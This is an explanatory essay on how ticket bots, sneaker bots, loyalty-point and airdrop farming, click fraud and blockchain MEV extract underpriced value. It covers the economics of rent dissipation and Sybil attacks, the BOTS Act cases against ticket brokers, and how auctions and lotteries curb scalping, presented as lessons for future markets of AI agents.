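# What ticket bots, loyalty point farming and blockchain MEV predict about economies of AI agents

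## What do ticket bots, points farmers and blockchain traders have in common?

Many institutions sell or give away things for less than they are worth. Concert promoters price tickets below what fans would pay, banks give points for card spending, and software projects send free tokens to their early users. Economists use the word "rent" for the difference between what something is worth to the taker and what the taker pays for it. For more than twenty years, people have written programs called bots to collect these rents in bulk.

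The history of these programs matters more now that AI agents can do the same work on almost any site. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using websites, software and payments. Such agents may come to trade with one another in the kind of market that *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Five older forms of extraction offer evidence about how such a market might go wrong and what helps.

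- Ticket and sneaker bots buy concert seats or limited-edition shoes in the first moments of a sale, faster and in larger numbers than a person could. Their operators then resell at a higher price, which is called scalping.
- Loyalty programs give miles, points or cash back to people who spend money in a certain way. Farmers do the rewarded thing only for the reward, for instance by buying something close to cash on a credit card, turning it back into money and keeping the points (manufactured spending).
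- Advertisers often pay websites for each view or click. In click fraud, someone who profits from the count has software do the clicking, and the industry calls the result invalid traffic because no interested person is behind it.
- In an airdrop, a crypto project distributes free tokens, usually to past users of its service. Farmers guess that an airdrop is coming, open hundreds of wallets and make a few small transactions from each, so that every wallet resembles a customer.
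- On a blockchain, a shared public ledger, whoever assembles the next block of transactions chooses which ones go in and in what order. The profit available from that choice is maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### What the institution gives away

Ticket and sneaker sellers give away part of a good's value by pricing it too low. Loyalty programs, advertisers and airdrops instead pay for behavior they can measure, as a proxy for what the sponsor wants. Card spending is a proxy for loyalty, a click for interest in a product, and wallet activity for real use of a service. Farmers produce the spending, clicks or wallet activity without the loyalty, interest or real use.

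MEV arises in financial trading, where nobody set out to give anything away, but it belongs with the other cases because the traders exploit an ordering rule. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, traces the problem to the lack of a single queue. On a stock exchange, a central authority enforces a fixed order, often first come, first served. On most blockchains, the people who build blocks don't have to follow such a rule, and submitted transactions wait in a pool called the mempool, which is public by default.

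In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the term MEV, traced how a trader bought the token and sold it to the bidder within a single transaction. Any bot could see the offer, but only the first to act on it could profit. The paper counted at least $6 million of such risk-free trades. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research, cites $233.8 million from one other type of trade, between blockchain exchanges and conventional crypto exchanges, over the 19 months to March 2025. The two sums cover different types of trade, so they don't give a growth rate, but the business has clearly grown.

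These categories overlap somewhat. A first-come, first-served ticket sale also gives away places in an order, so being fast helps there too.

### When extraction pays

An operator's profit from any of these schemes is roughly

n(pv − c) − F

Here n is the number of accounts or attempts, v the reward from each, p the chance that the institution fails to catch it, c the cost of each account, and F the cost of setting up. Suppose a reward is worth $20, 60 percent of accounts escape detection, an account costs $4 and the setup costs $10,000. Each account brings in $12 on average, which leaves $8 after its own cost, so the operator breaks even at 1,250 accounts. At 10,000 accounts the profit is $70,000.

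The setup cost, which AI agents may lower, determines how big an operation has to be, but getting bigger helps only if pv − c is positive. Suppose the institution improves its detection so that only 40 percent of accounts survive. The margin halves to $4, and the operator needs 2,500 accounts to break even. The obvious response is to open more accounts. Each additional account loses money only when survival falls below 20 percent.

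In real cases, the reward tends to fall as n grows, because a reseller with thousands of seats pushes down the resale price and a fixed pool of free tokens is split among more wallets. Companies can also detect accounts in groups. If a company notices that 500 accounts share a payment card, it can close them all, so a large operator faces some risk of losing everything at once rather than a steady 40 percent loss.

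The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the ticket broker Elite Events contains a fairly complete inventory of what goes into c. The FTC alleged that the company used hundreds of accounts with invented names or employees' names, virtual credit cards that generated thousands of card numbers, proxy services that disguised where purchases came from, and browsers that run many separate sessions. It also alleged that the company employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. "Bot" is therefore a loose word for the trade, since people do the work where software fails and wages are low. The formula applies to them too.

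The rewards can be far larger than these costs. In October 2026 the US government sued another broker, REPS & Company, over purchases that included tickets to a 2023 Beyoncé concert in Kansas City. According to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026), the government alleges that REPS used roughly 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to the concert and made $833,323 by reselling them, or about $640 per account. Each account may also be used for other events, since the suit covers 18.5 million tickets to more than 83,000 events, according to *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026). If the allegations are right, the Kansas City purchases would still have been profitable had each account cost a few dollars more.

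### How competition eats the rent

A rent that one operator can take will attract others, and they will spend money to beat each other to it. Rent dissipation is the loss from this spending. The standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, is a contest that works like a raffle. Each rival buys as many entries as they like, and their chance of winning equals their share of all the entries.

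*The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) derives how much rivals spend competing for a prize. If rival i spends Gᵢ on a prize worth V, its expected profit is V × Gᵢ / (the sum of everyone's spending) − Gᵢ. Each rival keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only one dollar. With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

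If ten rivals compete for a $1,000 prize and each spends $90, they spend $900 in total. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $100, and so expects to clear $10. No rival can do better by changing its spending alone. For example, one that spends $80 or $100 while the others stay at $90 expects to clear only $9.89.

More rivals will join as long as $10 is more than they could earn elsewhere. If they could earn only $1 elsewhere, the contest will grow to 31 rivals, who together will spend about $968 competing for the $1,000.

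In Corchón's equilibrium, total spending doesn't depend on the price of an entry. If the price halves, each rival buys twice as many entries. Cheaper tools therefore don't make the contest less wasteful, because rivals spend the same money on more accounts, clicks and traffic. Total spending falls when effort has less influence on who wins, and it falls to zero when effort has none, which is a reason to examine the allocation rule closely.

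The raffle is a simplification, but *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds the same fraction, (n − 1)/n, in a special case with one prize. That paper studies a different problem, in which people spend money or effort on actions meant to prove their quality. In its main model, making the action harder for everyone leaves the wasted share unchanged. Experiments suggest that real contestants spend more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports a median excess of 72 percent across the studies it reviews. At that rate the ten rivals would together spend about $1,550 to win $1,000. The figure may not carry over to professional operators, because some of the explanations the paper lists, such as the pleasure of winning, presumably matter less to a firm than to a person in a laboratory.

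Fake accounts, proxy servers and hours of hired clicking use up real resources, whereas a fee only transfers the rent to someone else. Spending on MEV is largely of the second kind. Searchers, the traders whose software looks for MEV, bid against each other for position. Daian and colleagues recorded one bot raising its bid by 15 percent within 1.7 seconds after a competitor appeared. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) reports that searchers hand over about 80 percent of the value they extract to the largest builders, the firms that assemble blocks. The share is 95 to 100 percent for sandwich attacks, in which a searcher trades just before and just after a victim to profit from the price movement. In the raffle model, five equal rivals would spend 80 percent of the rent and twenty would spend 95 percent. The model fits only loosely, since hundreds of searchers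 deal with each of the two biggest builders, but searchers do lose most of the rent. It goes to the builders and those they pay, which leaves sandwich victims no better off.

### One operator, many accounts

Institutions usually try to spread a benefit by limiting it, such as to four tickets per customer or one sign-up bonus per person. The limit works only if the institution can tell customers apart. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants, and most large-scale extraction depends on this. MEV is the main exception, because a searcher only needs to be first. The FTC says that Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, used thousands of fake Ticketmaster accounts to get past purchase limits and bought at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *FTC sues ticket reseller*, 2025).

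In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed why this is so hard to stop. He considered a computer on a network that has to determine whether two unfamiliar identities belong to the same participant. It has three possible sources of information: a trusted agency, its own tests, and reports from identities it has already accepted.

Without an agency, the computer can set each stranger a task that uses up some resource, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's resources can pass as 1,000 different participants. The tests also have to run at the same moment, because otherwise one machine could take them one after another under an unlimited number of names. Letting participants vouch for newcomers makes matters worse, because enough false identities can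 vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

The result leaves an institution two options. It can make each identity expensive, but attackers can still have as many as they can afford, and poor users may be shut out first. Or it can rely on an authority that vouches for one identity per person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that uniqueness, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and costly at scale. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. A ticket site is a central authority of a sort, but if it knows only a customer's email address, phone number and card number, it is not much better than Douceur's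 computer at telling whether two accounts belong to the same person.

### Five defenses and three tests

Institutions have tried five kinds of defense, and each acts on a different part of the profit formula.

| Defense | Example | Effect on n(pv − c) − F |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Close accounts that share a device or card | Lowers p |
| Prohibit | Fine brokers who evade ticket limits | Adds an expected penalty |
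| Charge | Require a fee or deposit for each account | Raises c |
| Tie to an identity | Print the buyer's name on the ticket and check it at the door | Limits n |
| Change the rule | Auction the good, or stop rewarding the stand-in | Lowers v, ideally to zero |

These categories overlap in practice. Changing the rule to a random draw ends the race to be first, as does batch allocation more generally, where the institution collects requests over a period and treats them together. But an operator with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 entries in the draw, which recreates Tullock's raffle. The draw therefore also needs an identity check, perhaps proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one distinct person.

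A defense worked if it passes three tests, and the first is that extraction fell. Extraction can be measured by the share of tickets that reach resale sites, the share of an airdrop that farmers collect, or the money that victims lose. These measures are better evidence than the number of blocked bots, which companies like to publish, because that number rises when attackers try harder as well as when the filter improves.

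The second test is whether the extraction has moved elsewhere. Brokers blocked on one site can go to another, and an operator whose software stops working can hire people instead, so a fall in one place is weak evidence of an overall fall until someone has checked the likely alternatives.

Finally, honest users must not have borne most of the burden. An operator can pass a one-minute check at little expense by automating it or paying someone a low wage to do it, but the same check takes a million genuine customers more than 16,000 hours in total.

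## Why have bans and bot detection not ended ticket and sneaker bots?

In 2010, US prosecutors charged the men behind Wiseguy Tickets, a company that had bought about 1.5 million tickets since 2002 and made more than $25 million by reselling them to brokers. Its software opened thousands of connections to Ticketmaster as a sale began and solved the CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles meant to keep software out. No federal law dealt with ticket bots, so the prosecutors relied on fraud and computer-hacking statutes. Three of the men pleaded guilty, and in 2011 they got probation.

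Wiseguy beat other buyers mostly by being fast. A broker today also needs many accounts that pass as different customers, because sellers watch for accounts that share a name, a payment card or an internet address.

### Inside a ticket brokerage

The fullest public description of such a business is the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Elite Events, the Georgia broker with the virtual cards and hundreds of hired buyers. Elite settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations, but many of them quote the firm's own emails and training documents.

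In its "playbook", Elite instructed staff to choose targets by following social media trends, subscribing to ticket sellers' alerts and using software that tracks artists' popularity. One of the two owners then told the buyers, whom the company called pullers, which concert, price and sections to go for. The pullers had accounts and card numbers ready before the sale opened. The multi-session browsers let one person hold several places in the same queue. Elite listed the tickets on sites such as StubHub, often at two to six times what it had paid.

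For one Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, Elite's owner emailed more than fifty people, telling them to "buy all we can." The purchase limit was between four and eight tickets, but they used at least 55 accounts to buy 409. The tickets cost $50 to $75 each, and Elite resold them for about $120 to $200.

Pullers worked on commission, and many lived in Egypt or the Philippines. Their advertised pay was $400 to $600 in a good week for 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket. Elite made a profit of more than $3.5 million, or about $40 a ticket, on 86,869 tickets to events where it broke the limits.

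Brokers also get much of what they need from outside suppliers. A software firm rented Elite a browser "Designed for Resellers" at $175 a month per license, and another vendor supplied 20 American internet addresses for a single puller in the Philippines. Key Investment Group, the Maryland broker, allegedly bought hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts from strangers. Each supplier serves many brokers, so they share the cost of beating a new defense, and a broker can switch suppliers if one's product stops working.

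Detection did hurt Elite. In February 2025 the same owner wrote that the company would start providing proxies to all its pullers because accounts were "getting busted." Ticketmaster had made the accounts less likely to last, and Elite responded by spending slightly more on each one, which it could afford at $40 a ticket.

### Bots that became scarce themselves

Sneaker bots do a simpler job. They watch a shop's website until a limited-edition shoe appears, add it to the basket and pay before a person could finish typing an address. Most users are individuals who buy the software from small developers, and many also subscribe to chat groups that share release dates and settings.

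Developers usually limited the number of licenses, because a bot gives no advantage if everybody chasing a shoe has it, and a shop that learns to recognize it can block all its users at once. Since licenses were scarce, people also bought them to resell. Around 2020, a license for a well-regarded bot might cost a few hundred dollars from the developer and resell for several thousand. A sneaker reseller who paid thousands for a bot had given much of the expected profit to the license's seller before buying any shoes.

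The same methods work on anything scarce and underpriced. In 2026 a finding about scalper bots at a memory chip retailer drew attention to that market. Most figures of this kind come from companies that sell bot protection and so have a commercial interest in the results. These companies also tend to count website requests. A bot that checks a product page every few seconds makes thousands of requests and may never buy anything, so such counts are a poor measure of how many chips scalpers bought.

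### A law with few cases

A January 2016 report on ticketing by the New York Attorney General's office found that one broker's bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in under a minute, despite a four-ticket limit. Resale prices averaged 49 percent above face value.

The investigators also found that only about 46 percent of tickets to popular concerts went on sale to the general public. The industry reserved the rest for insiders or for presales to groups such as holders of a particular credit card. Bots therefore worsened a shortage that sellers had partly created, and even a perfect bot filter would have left the public competing for fewer than half the seats.

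Congress unanimously passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, that December. The Act bans circumventing a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or queue rules. It also bars people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers only tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to sneakers or memory chips.

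The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, expected the FTC to bring so few cases that the penalties would be insignificant. That forecast was accurate for years. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers that it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets with automated software and false identities. It filed no more until August 2025, when TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme for Taylor Swift* described the law as one that "has rarely been enforced."

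The expected penalty for brokers who break the law has been low, because penalties have been both unlikely and small. The three New York brokers agreed to penalties of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they couldn't afford the rest. Elite's owners agreed to more than $10.7 million and, according to the FTC, will pay $300,000 for the same reason. The $300,000 is less than 9 percent of the profit the FTC attributed to their over-limit events, so the scheme would have been worthwhile even if they had known from the start that they would be caught and pay that amount.

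The settlement also bars Elite's owners from using multiple accounts or internet addresses to get around ticket limits, and from paying with cards in other people's names. If they lied about their finances, they owe the full $10.7 million. An order like this can stop one broker from buying tickets this way, but whether it deters other brokers depends on how often they see such orders imposed.

Taylor Kurth's case suggests that legal action may not deter people who evade ticket sellers' controls. In 2018 Kurth settled with the state of Washington over the use of software to evade Ticketmaster's controls. The FTC now accuses Kurth, as an executive of Key Investment Group, of doing much the same thing.

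The FTC has become more active, with two broker cases in 2026. The larger is the October suit against REPS & Company, which the government says has spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets since 2022. REPS did much of this buying while the FTC was bringing no cases under the Act. Giacomazzo reports an alleged profit of at least $120.8 million from high-demand shows and an internal manual, the "Error Bible," that helped workers get past Ticketmaster's blocks. Profit averaged about $22 a ticket on 5,430 tickets for one Pitbull concert, compared with $109 a ticket for Beyoncé in Kansas City. Brokers can't be sure of a large markup, which may be why they buy so widely.

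### The broker that said it used no bots

Key Investment Group's case raised the question of whether the BOTS Act applies to people who fill in the forms themselves.

The FTC says the company spent nearly $57 million on 379,776 tickets in just over a year, or about $150 each, and resold a portion of them for about $64 million. That portion alone brought in about $7 million more than all the tickets had cost, before wages, fees and other expenses. The company had allegedly obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. It used SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone cards at once, to receive the codes that Ticketmaster texts to customers.

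A ticket broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to Taylor Swift's concert in Las Vegas on March 25, 2023, an average of 5.6 per account when the limit was six. Ticketmaster's website stops an account from ordering more than the limit in a single purchase, but a broker with 49 accounts can buy hundreds of tickets without any order exceeding it.

The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) lists the company's resale revenue as $119,227 from that concert and $20,901 from 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen show. The second figure is less than $14 a ticket, so both are presumably what remained after subtracting the purchase price. The opinion's total of 107,265 tickets from November 2022 to December 2023 is smaller than the total in the FTC's announcement, probably because the opinion counts only some of the purchases.

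In July 2025, before the FTC had sued, Key Investment Group asked a court to declare that it was not breaking the law. Pollstar (2025) quotes its claim that Ticketmaster had "expressly and impliedly authorized" its use of multiple accounts, some under false names. After the FTC sued in August, the company asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that Congress had meant the Act for people who use bots, and that the company didn't use any.

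Judge George Russell rejected this argument on April 28, 2026. The Act applies to "any person" who circumvents a control, and the word "bot" appears only in its nickname. The judge added that people working together can do the same harm as software. Two senators, one of whom helped draft the law, told the court they had never understood it to cover only bots. The judge also rejected arguments that the law was too vague and that the FTC was claiming a power too important for Congress to have granted by implication.

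The ruling only decided whether the case could go ahead, so the judge had to assume that the FTC's facts were true. The company may still show that Ticketmaster condoned what it did. That could be difficult, because the judge wrote that the law's reach "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies." The FTC lists the case as pending. A separate constitutional challenge also survived, and in May the FTC asked the judge to reconsider (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says BOTS Act Case Judge Overlooked Its Dismissal Arg*).

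If other courts agree with Russell, brokers won't be able to escape the Act by paying people to buy tickets instead of using software. The FTC will still have to find the brokers, and a hired buyer is harder to tell from a fan than a bot is.

### Screening buyers before the sale

Sellers can also check buyers before a sale. Under Ticketmaster's Verified Fan program, people register days ahead, the company tries to weed out bots and scalpers, and those it selects get a code that lets them buy. Ticketmaster then has days to examine an account instead of the seconds available during checkout.

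The best-known test was the sale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in November 2022. About 3.5 million people registered. Ticketmaster invited 1.5 million of them and put the other two million on a waiting list. According to Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, 14 million users visited the site on the day of the sale, and it received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. Many came from bots without a presale code. Fortune (2025) reports that fans and attacks by brokers' bots overwhelmed the site. Ticketmaster sold more than two million tickets that day, but it slowed the queues, postponed part of the presale and then canceled the sale to the general public.

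The codes may have protected the tickets better than they protected the website. Ticketmaster said a few days later that less than 5 percent of the tour's tickets had been resold or posted for resale. If true, that is a good result for such a popular tour, but it is the company's own early count, and brokers can list tickets later. Some brokers certainly got through. Key Investment Group presumably used its 49 accounts to buy tickets in one of the presales or a later invitation-only sale, since the public sale never took place.

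Whatever protection these measures gave genuine fans, they also shut many out and made others wait. Two million registered but were not invited, and many who had a code spent hours in a queue that appeared frozen.

Registration is also vulnerable because signing up is free and an operator has time to enter every account without a fast checkout bot. In October 2026, automated sign-ups reportedly overwhelmed registration for Raye's concerts at the Royal Albert Hall in London.

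### Do sellers want the bots gone?

A ticket platform that also runs a resale market has a reason to tolerate brokers. Suppose it takes 25 percent of every sale. When a fan buys a $100 ticket directly, the platform earns $25. If a broker buys the ticket instead and resells it there for $200, the platform earns another $50.

The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025, alleging roughly this behavior. They say Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). The FTC cites an email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed ticket limits. An internal review had found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster also gave brokers TradeDesk, software that shows them, on one screen, the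 tickets bought through many accounts.

The FTC alleges that in 2021 Ticketmaster considered having an outside firm verify customers' identities but decided against it because it was "too effective." The FTC chose this quotation, and the surrounding documents may make it look better or worse. But if the FTC's account is right, brokers kept getting through partly because Ticketmaster had turned down a tool that would have stopped more of them.

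Live Nation denies wrongdoing. In its answer to the suit, it said it had spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on fighting scalpers and had blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). This effort is compatible with the FTC's allegations, because a company can block bots that threaten to crash its website and still tolerate brokers who are good customers.

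Ticketmaster argues that Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers, and that the FTC wants to "flip the Act on its head." It made the same argument in January, when it asked for a dismissal (Godoy, 2026, *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC’s ticket resale case*). After Russell's ruling in Maryland, the FTC pointed it out to the Los Angeles judge hearing the Ticketmaster case. Live Nation replied in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) that Key Investment Group was a straightforward target because it was a broker that had itself evaded the controls.

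Live Nation also warns that penalizing a platform whenever a broker beats its defenses could create a perverse incentive. The Act protects only the controls a seller chooses to have, so a platform with no ticket limits can't be liable for letting anyone evade them. The safest course for a platform may then be to remove its defenses, or to close its resale market and send fans to less reliable ones.

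This is a serious objection to a rule that punished every failure. The FTC's case is narrower. It rests partly on Ticketmaster's role in reselling the tickets, and the Act bans sales by someone who didn't take part in or control the evasion only if that seller knew, or should have known, how the tickets were obtained. TradeDesk is therefore important evidence, because if it showed Ticketmaster which brokers were using hundreds of accounts, the company will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

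In September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. Ticketmaster called the suit "misguided" (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*), but the company must now hand over internal records. In November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike 10 of the company's 12 remaining defenses. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has proposed October 2028.

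Fans' anger may not push Ticketmaster to act sooner, because performers who dislike its record on brokers have few other places to go. The FTC says Ticketmaster handles about 80 percent or more of major concert venues' ticketing, and the promoter of the Eras Tour said Ticketmaster's exclusive contracts with most of the tour's venues had left it no choice. In April 2026 a jury in a separate case brought by a group of states found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues. Live Nation is contesting the verdict. If it stands, the states will ask a judge, as early as February 2027, to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. A separation might make it easier for venues to switch to a seller with stricter checks, but Ticketmaster would still be tempted to earn fees on both the original sale and the resale unless it also gave up its resale market.

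## Do auctions, lotteries and resale limits stop scalping?

Bans and bot filters leave tickets underpriced, so anyone who gets past them still makes money. Auctions, lotteries and resale limits target that profit. An auction makes brokers pay what a ticket is worth, a lottery removes their advantage in getting one, and a resale limit forbids them to resell it for more. Which of these a seller will accept depends on why the seller set a low price.

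### Why sellers price low

Underpricing is older than the internet. When Charles Dickens gave readings in New York in 1868, the $2 tickets sold out in half a day and were reportedly worth as much as $20. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, retell this story and collect several explanations for low prices. The economist Gary Becker argued that people want to go to an event partly because others do. A concert that fails to sell out may lose much of its appeal, so a cautious promoter prices low to be sure of a full house. Some performers want poorer fans to be able to come, or hope that loyal fans will buy more from them over the years. Others may misjudge demand, since a venue with tens of thousands of seats often has only three or four prices.

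A promoter who misjudges demand or fears empty seats has little reason to object to an auction, which sets the highest prices at which every seat sells. Those prices could exclude poorer fans, so a performer who wants them to attend has a very good reason to oppose an auction, but might accept a lottery or a ban on resale.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Budish called the various reasons for low prices plausible. But he found it hard to explain why sellers combine low prices with open resale, because the discount then goes to the fastest reseller.

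### What resale is worth

Economists generally view resale more favorably than fans do, because it moves seats to people who will pay more for them. *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimated the size of that benefit using Ticketmaster's sales records for major rock concerts and records of resales. Its model covers how hard people try for a ticket, whether they buy at face value or wait, and whether they trade afterwards. Resale raised allocative efficiency, roughly the total value attendees place on being there, by 5 percent on average. A third of that gain was lost to the costs of trading and the extra effort fans and brokers put into being first.

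The gain is small partly because the keenest fans already try hardest at the original sale, so it allocates seats much better than chance would. The share lost is sensitive to the model's details. *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010), an earlier draft by the same economists, put it at more than half.

In the draft's simulation of a market where trading costs nothing, resellers captured more value than they created, and the people who attended the concerts lost the most.

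These estimates describe a market with less resale than today's. At the draft's 56 concerts, buyers resold only 5 percent of tickets on eBay or StubHub, and ordinary fans made 46 percent of those sales. By 2011, Ticketmaster estimated that 20 percent of tickets were resold. Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* argues that technology has since made it cheaper for professionals to buy in bulk and has increased competition for tickets. That could have used up the rest of the gain, although cheaper online trading would tend to increase it.

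### Ticketmaster's auctions

In 2003 Ticketmaster began to auction some of the best seats at certain concerts. Bidders named a price per ticket, the highest bidders got the best seats, and each winner paid their own bid. Bhave and Budish obtained the company's data for all 22 tours that used the auctions in 2007, covering 576 concerts. To find out what a broker could have earned, they looked for eBay sales of tickets to the same concert in the same section and row.

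The average auction price was $274, and equivalent seats sold for $6.07 more on eBay after fees, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A broker who bought at face value, which averaged $145, would have made a profit of about $136 per ticket. The auctions therefore removed more than 95 percent of the profit and roughly doubled what performers took in for those seats.

Experienced bidders did a little better. The top 1 percent, who bid for 16 percent of the volume, made $19 a ticket before accounting for their time and the risk of a bad guess. Inexperienced bidders sometimes overpaid badly, because winners paid their full bid even when a much lower one would have won. Bhave and Budish suggest charging the same price for every seat in a row, which would make such mistakes less costly.

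Most seats at these concerts still sold at fixed prices, and brokers could buy those instead. The study shows that an auction removes the profit from reselling the seats it covers, but it doesn't show that brokers earned less overall.

The auctions peaked around 2005 to 2008 and then faded. In the summer of 2017 Bhave and Budish checked arena and stadium concerts in five large American cities and found none that used them. They speculate that fans like the simplicity of a posted price and find bidding for a concert seat distasteful. Fans also have a financial reason to dislike auctions. If a $50 ticket resells for $200, a fan who would have bought from a reseller pays no more in an auction at $200, but a fan who would have got the ticket at the original sale pays $150 more.

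Sellers have also found less conspicuous ways than auctions to raise prices. All 30 Major League Baseball teams varied ticket prices by game in 2017, and on average a team's most expensive game cost 2.2 times as much as its cheapest. The producers of the Broadway show *Hamilton* priced some seats at $895 after looking at resale prices. Such pricing takes much of the brokers' profit without an auction. Ticketmaster may not have minded losing its auctions, since it was expanding into resale, where it also earned fees.

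### Why a lottery can work when slots carry names

A public office can't very well auction its appointments. German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai gave visa interviews away free on a website, and scalpers took them and charged up to $500. Each booking carried a name, and applicants had to show identification, but this didn't stop the trade. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, explain how it worked:

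1. The scalper's software watches the website and books every new slot under an invented name.
2. People who need an appointment find none left, so they pay the scalper if the price is below what the appointment is worth to them.
3. The scalper cancels an invented booking and rebooks the slot in the client's name before anyone else can react.

Bookings are free, so the scalper can take every slot without knowing how many will sell. People then pay the scalper because they have no hope of getting a slot directly. In the researchers' model, the scalper's profit is the price times the number of slots sold, minus a fixed cost. Suppose there are four slots and five applicants, each of whom values a slot at between 50 and 100 points, and the scalper's fixed cost is 150 points. The most profitable price is 60 points, at which the scalper on average sells 3.67 slots, takes in 220 points and makes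 a profit of 70. With only three applicants, the scalper can at best break even.

The researchers propose collecting applications over a period, such as a day, and drawing lots if there are too many. A canceled slot goes into the next day's draw. The published version calls this a batch system, and some economists have proposed a similar change for stock exchanges. Speed no longer helps, and a scalper can't transfer a slot booked under a fake name to a client. The scalper can only enter clients under their real names, which clients can do themselves for free.

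If five people enter a lottery for four slots, each has an 80 percent chance of getting one, whether or not they pay a scalper. If the scalper enters 95 invented names, everyone's chance drops to 4 percent, and paying the scalper still doesn't improve a client's odds.

The scalper could still try extortion by threatening to flood the draw with applications unless somebody pays. One payment protects every applicant, so in the model only about one person pays, and extortion is worthwhile only if that one fee covers the scalper's costs. A deposit refunded to people who turn up would stop the extortion too, because flooding the draw would then cost the scalper money.

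Under first come, first served, a small deposit does much less to stop scalping. In an example by Hakimov and colleagues, 20 people compete for 15 slots, each with a deposit of 2. The scalper charges 28 and still makes a profit of 259. A larger deposit would hurt the scalper more, but it would also be harder for poor applicants to afford.

### The laboratory test

To test the model's predictions, the researchers recruited 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin and paid them according to their results. Each of 40 groups had one scalper and five potential applicants, and played 40 rounds. The groups switched between the two booking systems, with either three or five people seeking the four slots.

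The draw made scalping unprofitable. The clearest comparison is from the second time each group played a system with five applicants. According to the 2019 draft, scalpers entered the market 79 percent of the time under first come, first served and 20.5 percent of the time under the draw. Their average result went from a gain of 23 points a round to a loss of 23, counting a scalper who stayed out as earning zero. Applicants' average payoff, adjusted for the shortage of slots, rose from 37 points to 69.

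It took scalpers some time to learn this. In the first round of the draw with five applicants, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered, but in the last round only six did. Applicants were more stubborn than the model assumes. Under first come, first served, they turned down the scalper's offer about a quarter of the time, even though the price was below what the slot was worth to them. People who urgently need a visa may be less willing to refuse, so real scalpers might earn more from a first-come system than those in the laboratory did.

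The draw ignored how much people wanted a slot, which is also a problem for concert tickets. Under first come, first served, slots went somewhat more often to the people who valued them most, because they were the ones who paid. When demand was high, both systems filled about 90 percent of slots. The draw did no better because a few scalpers kept entering it at a loss and blocking it with fake applications.

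### When names can be changed or invented

The draw works only if the office also prevents applicants from changing the name on an application and checks that name at the appointment. Hakimov and colleagues say explicitly that neither the draw nor the name rule is enough alone.

| | Names can change later | Names stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **First come, first served** | The scalper books everything under invented names and swaps clients in | The scalper takes clients' names in advance and books faster than they could |
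| **Draw** | The scalper floods the draw with invented names and sells whatever it wins | The scalper has nothing to sell |

Suppose the office holds a draw but lets winners change the name afterwards. If a scalper enters 10,000 fake names alongside five real applicants, each real applicant's chance falls from 80 percent to 0.04 percent, leaving them no better off than in a race against software.

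If scalpers can enter a draw under invented names but can't change the name on a slot they win, they earn nothing by flooding the draw, but the slots they win go unused. A draw must also prevent multiple entries for the same real person. Employers used such entries to exploit the US lottery for H-1B work visas.

The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the system probably wouldn't work for major concerts and sporting events, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome. The system suits public offices and overbooked trains better.

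### Sneakers, trains and concert seats

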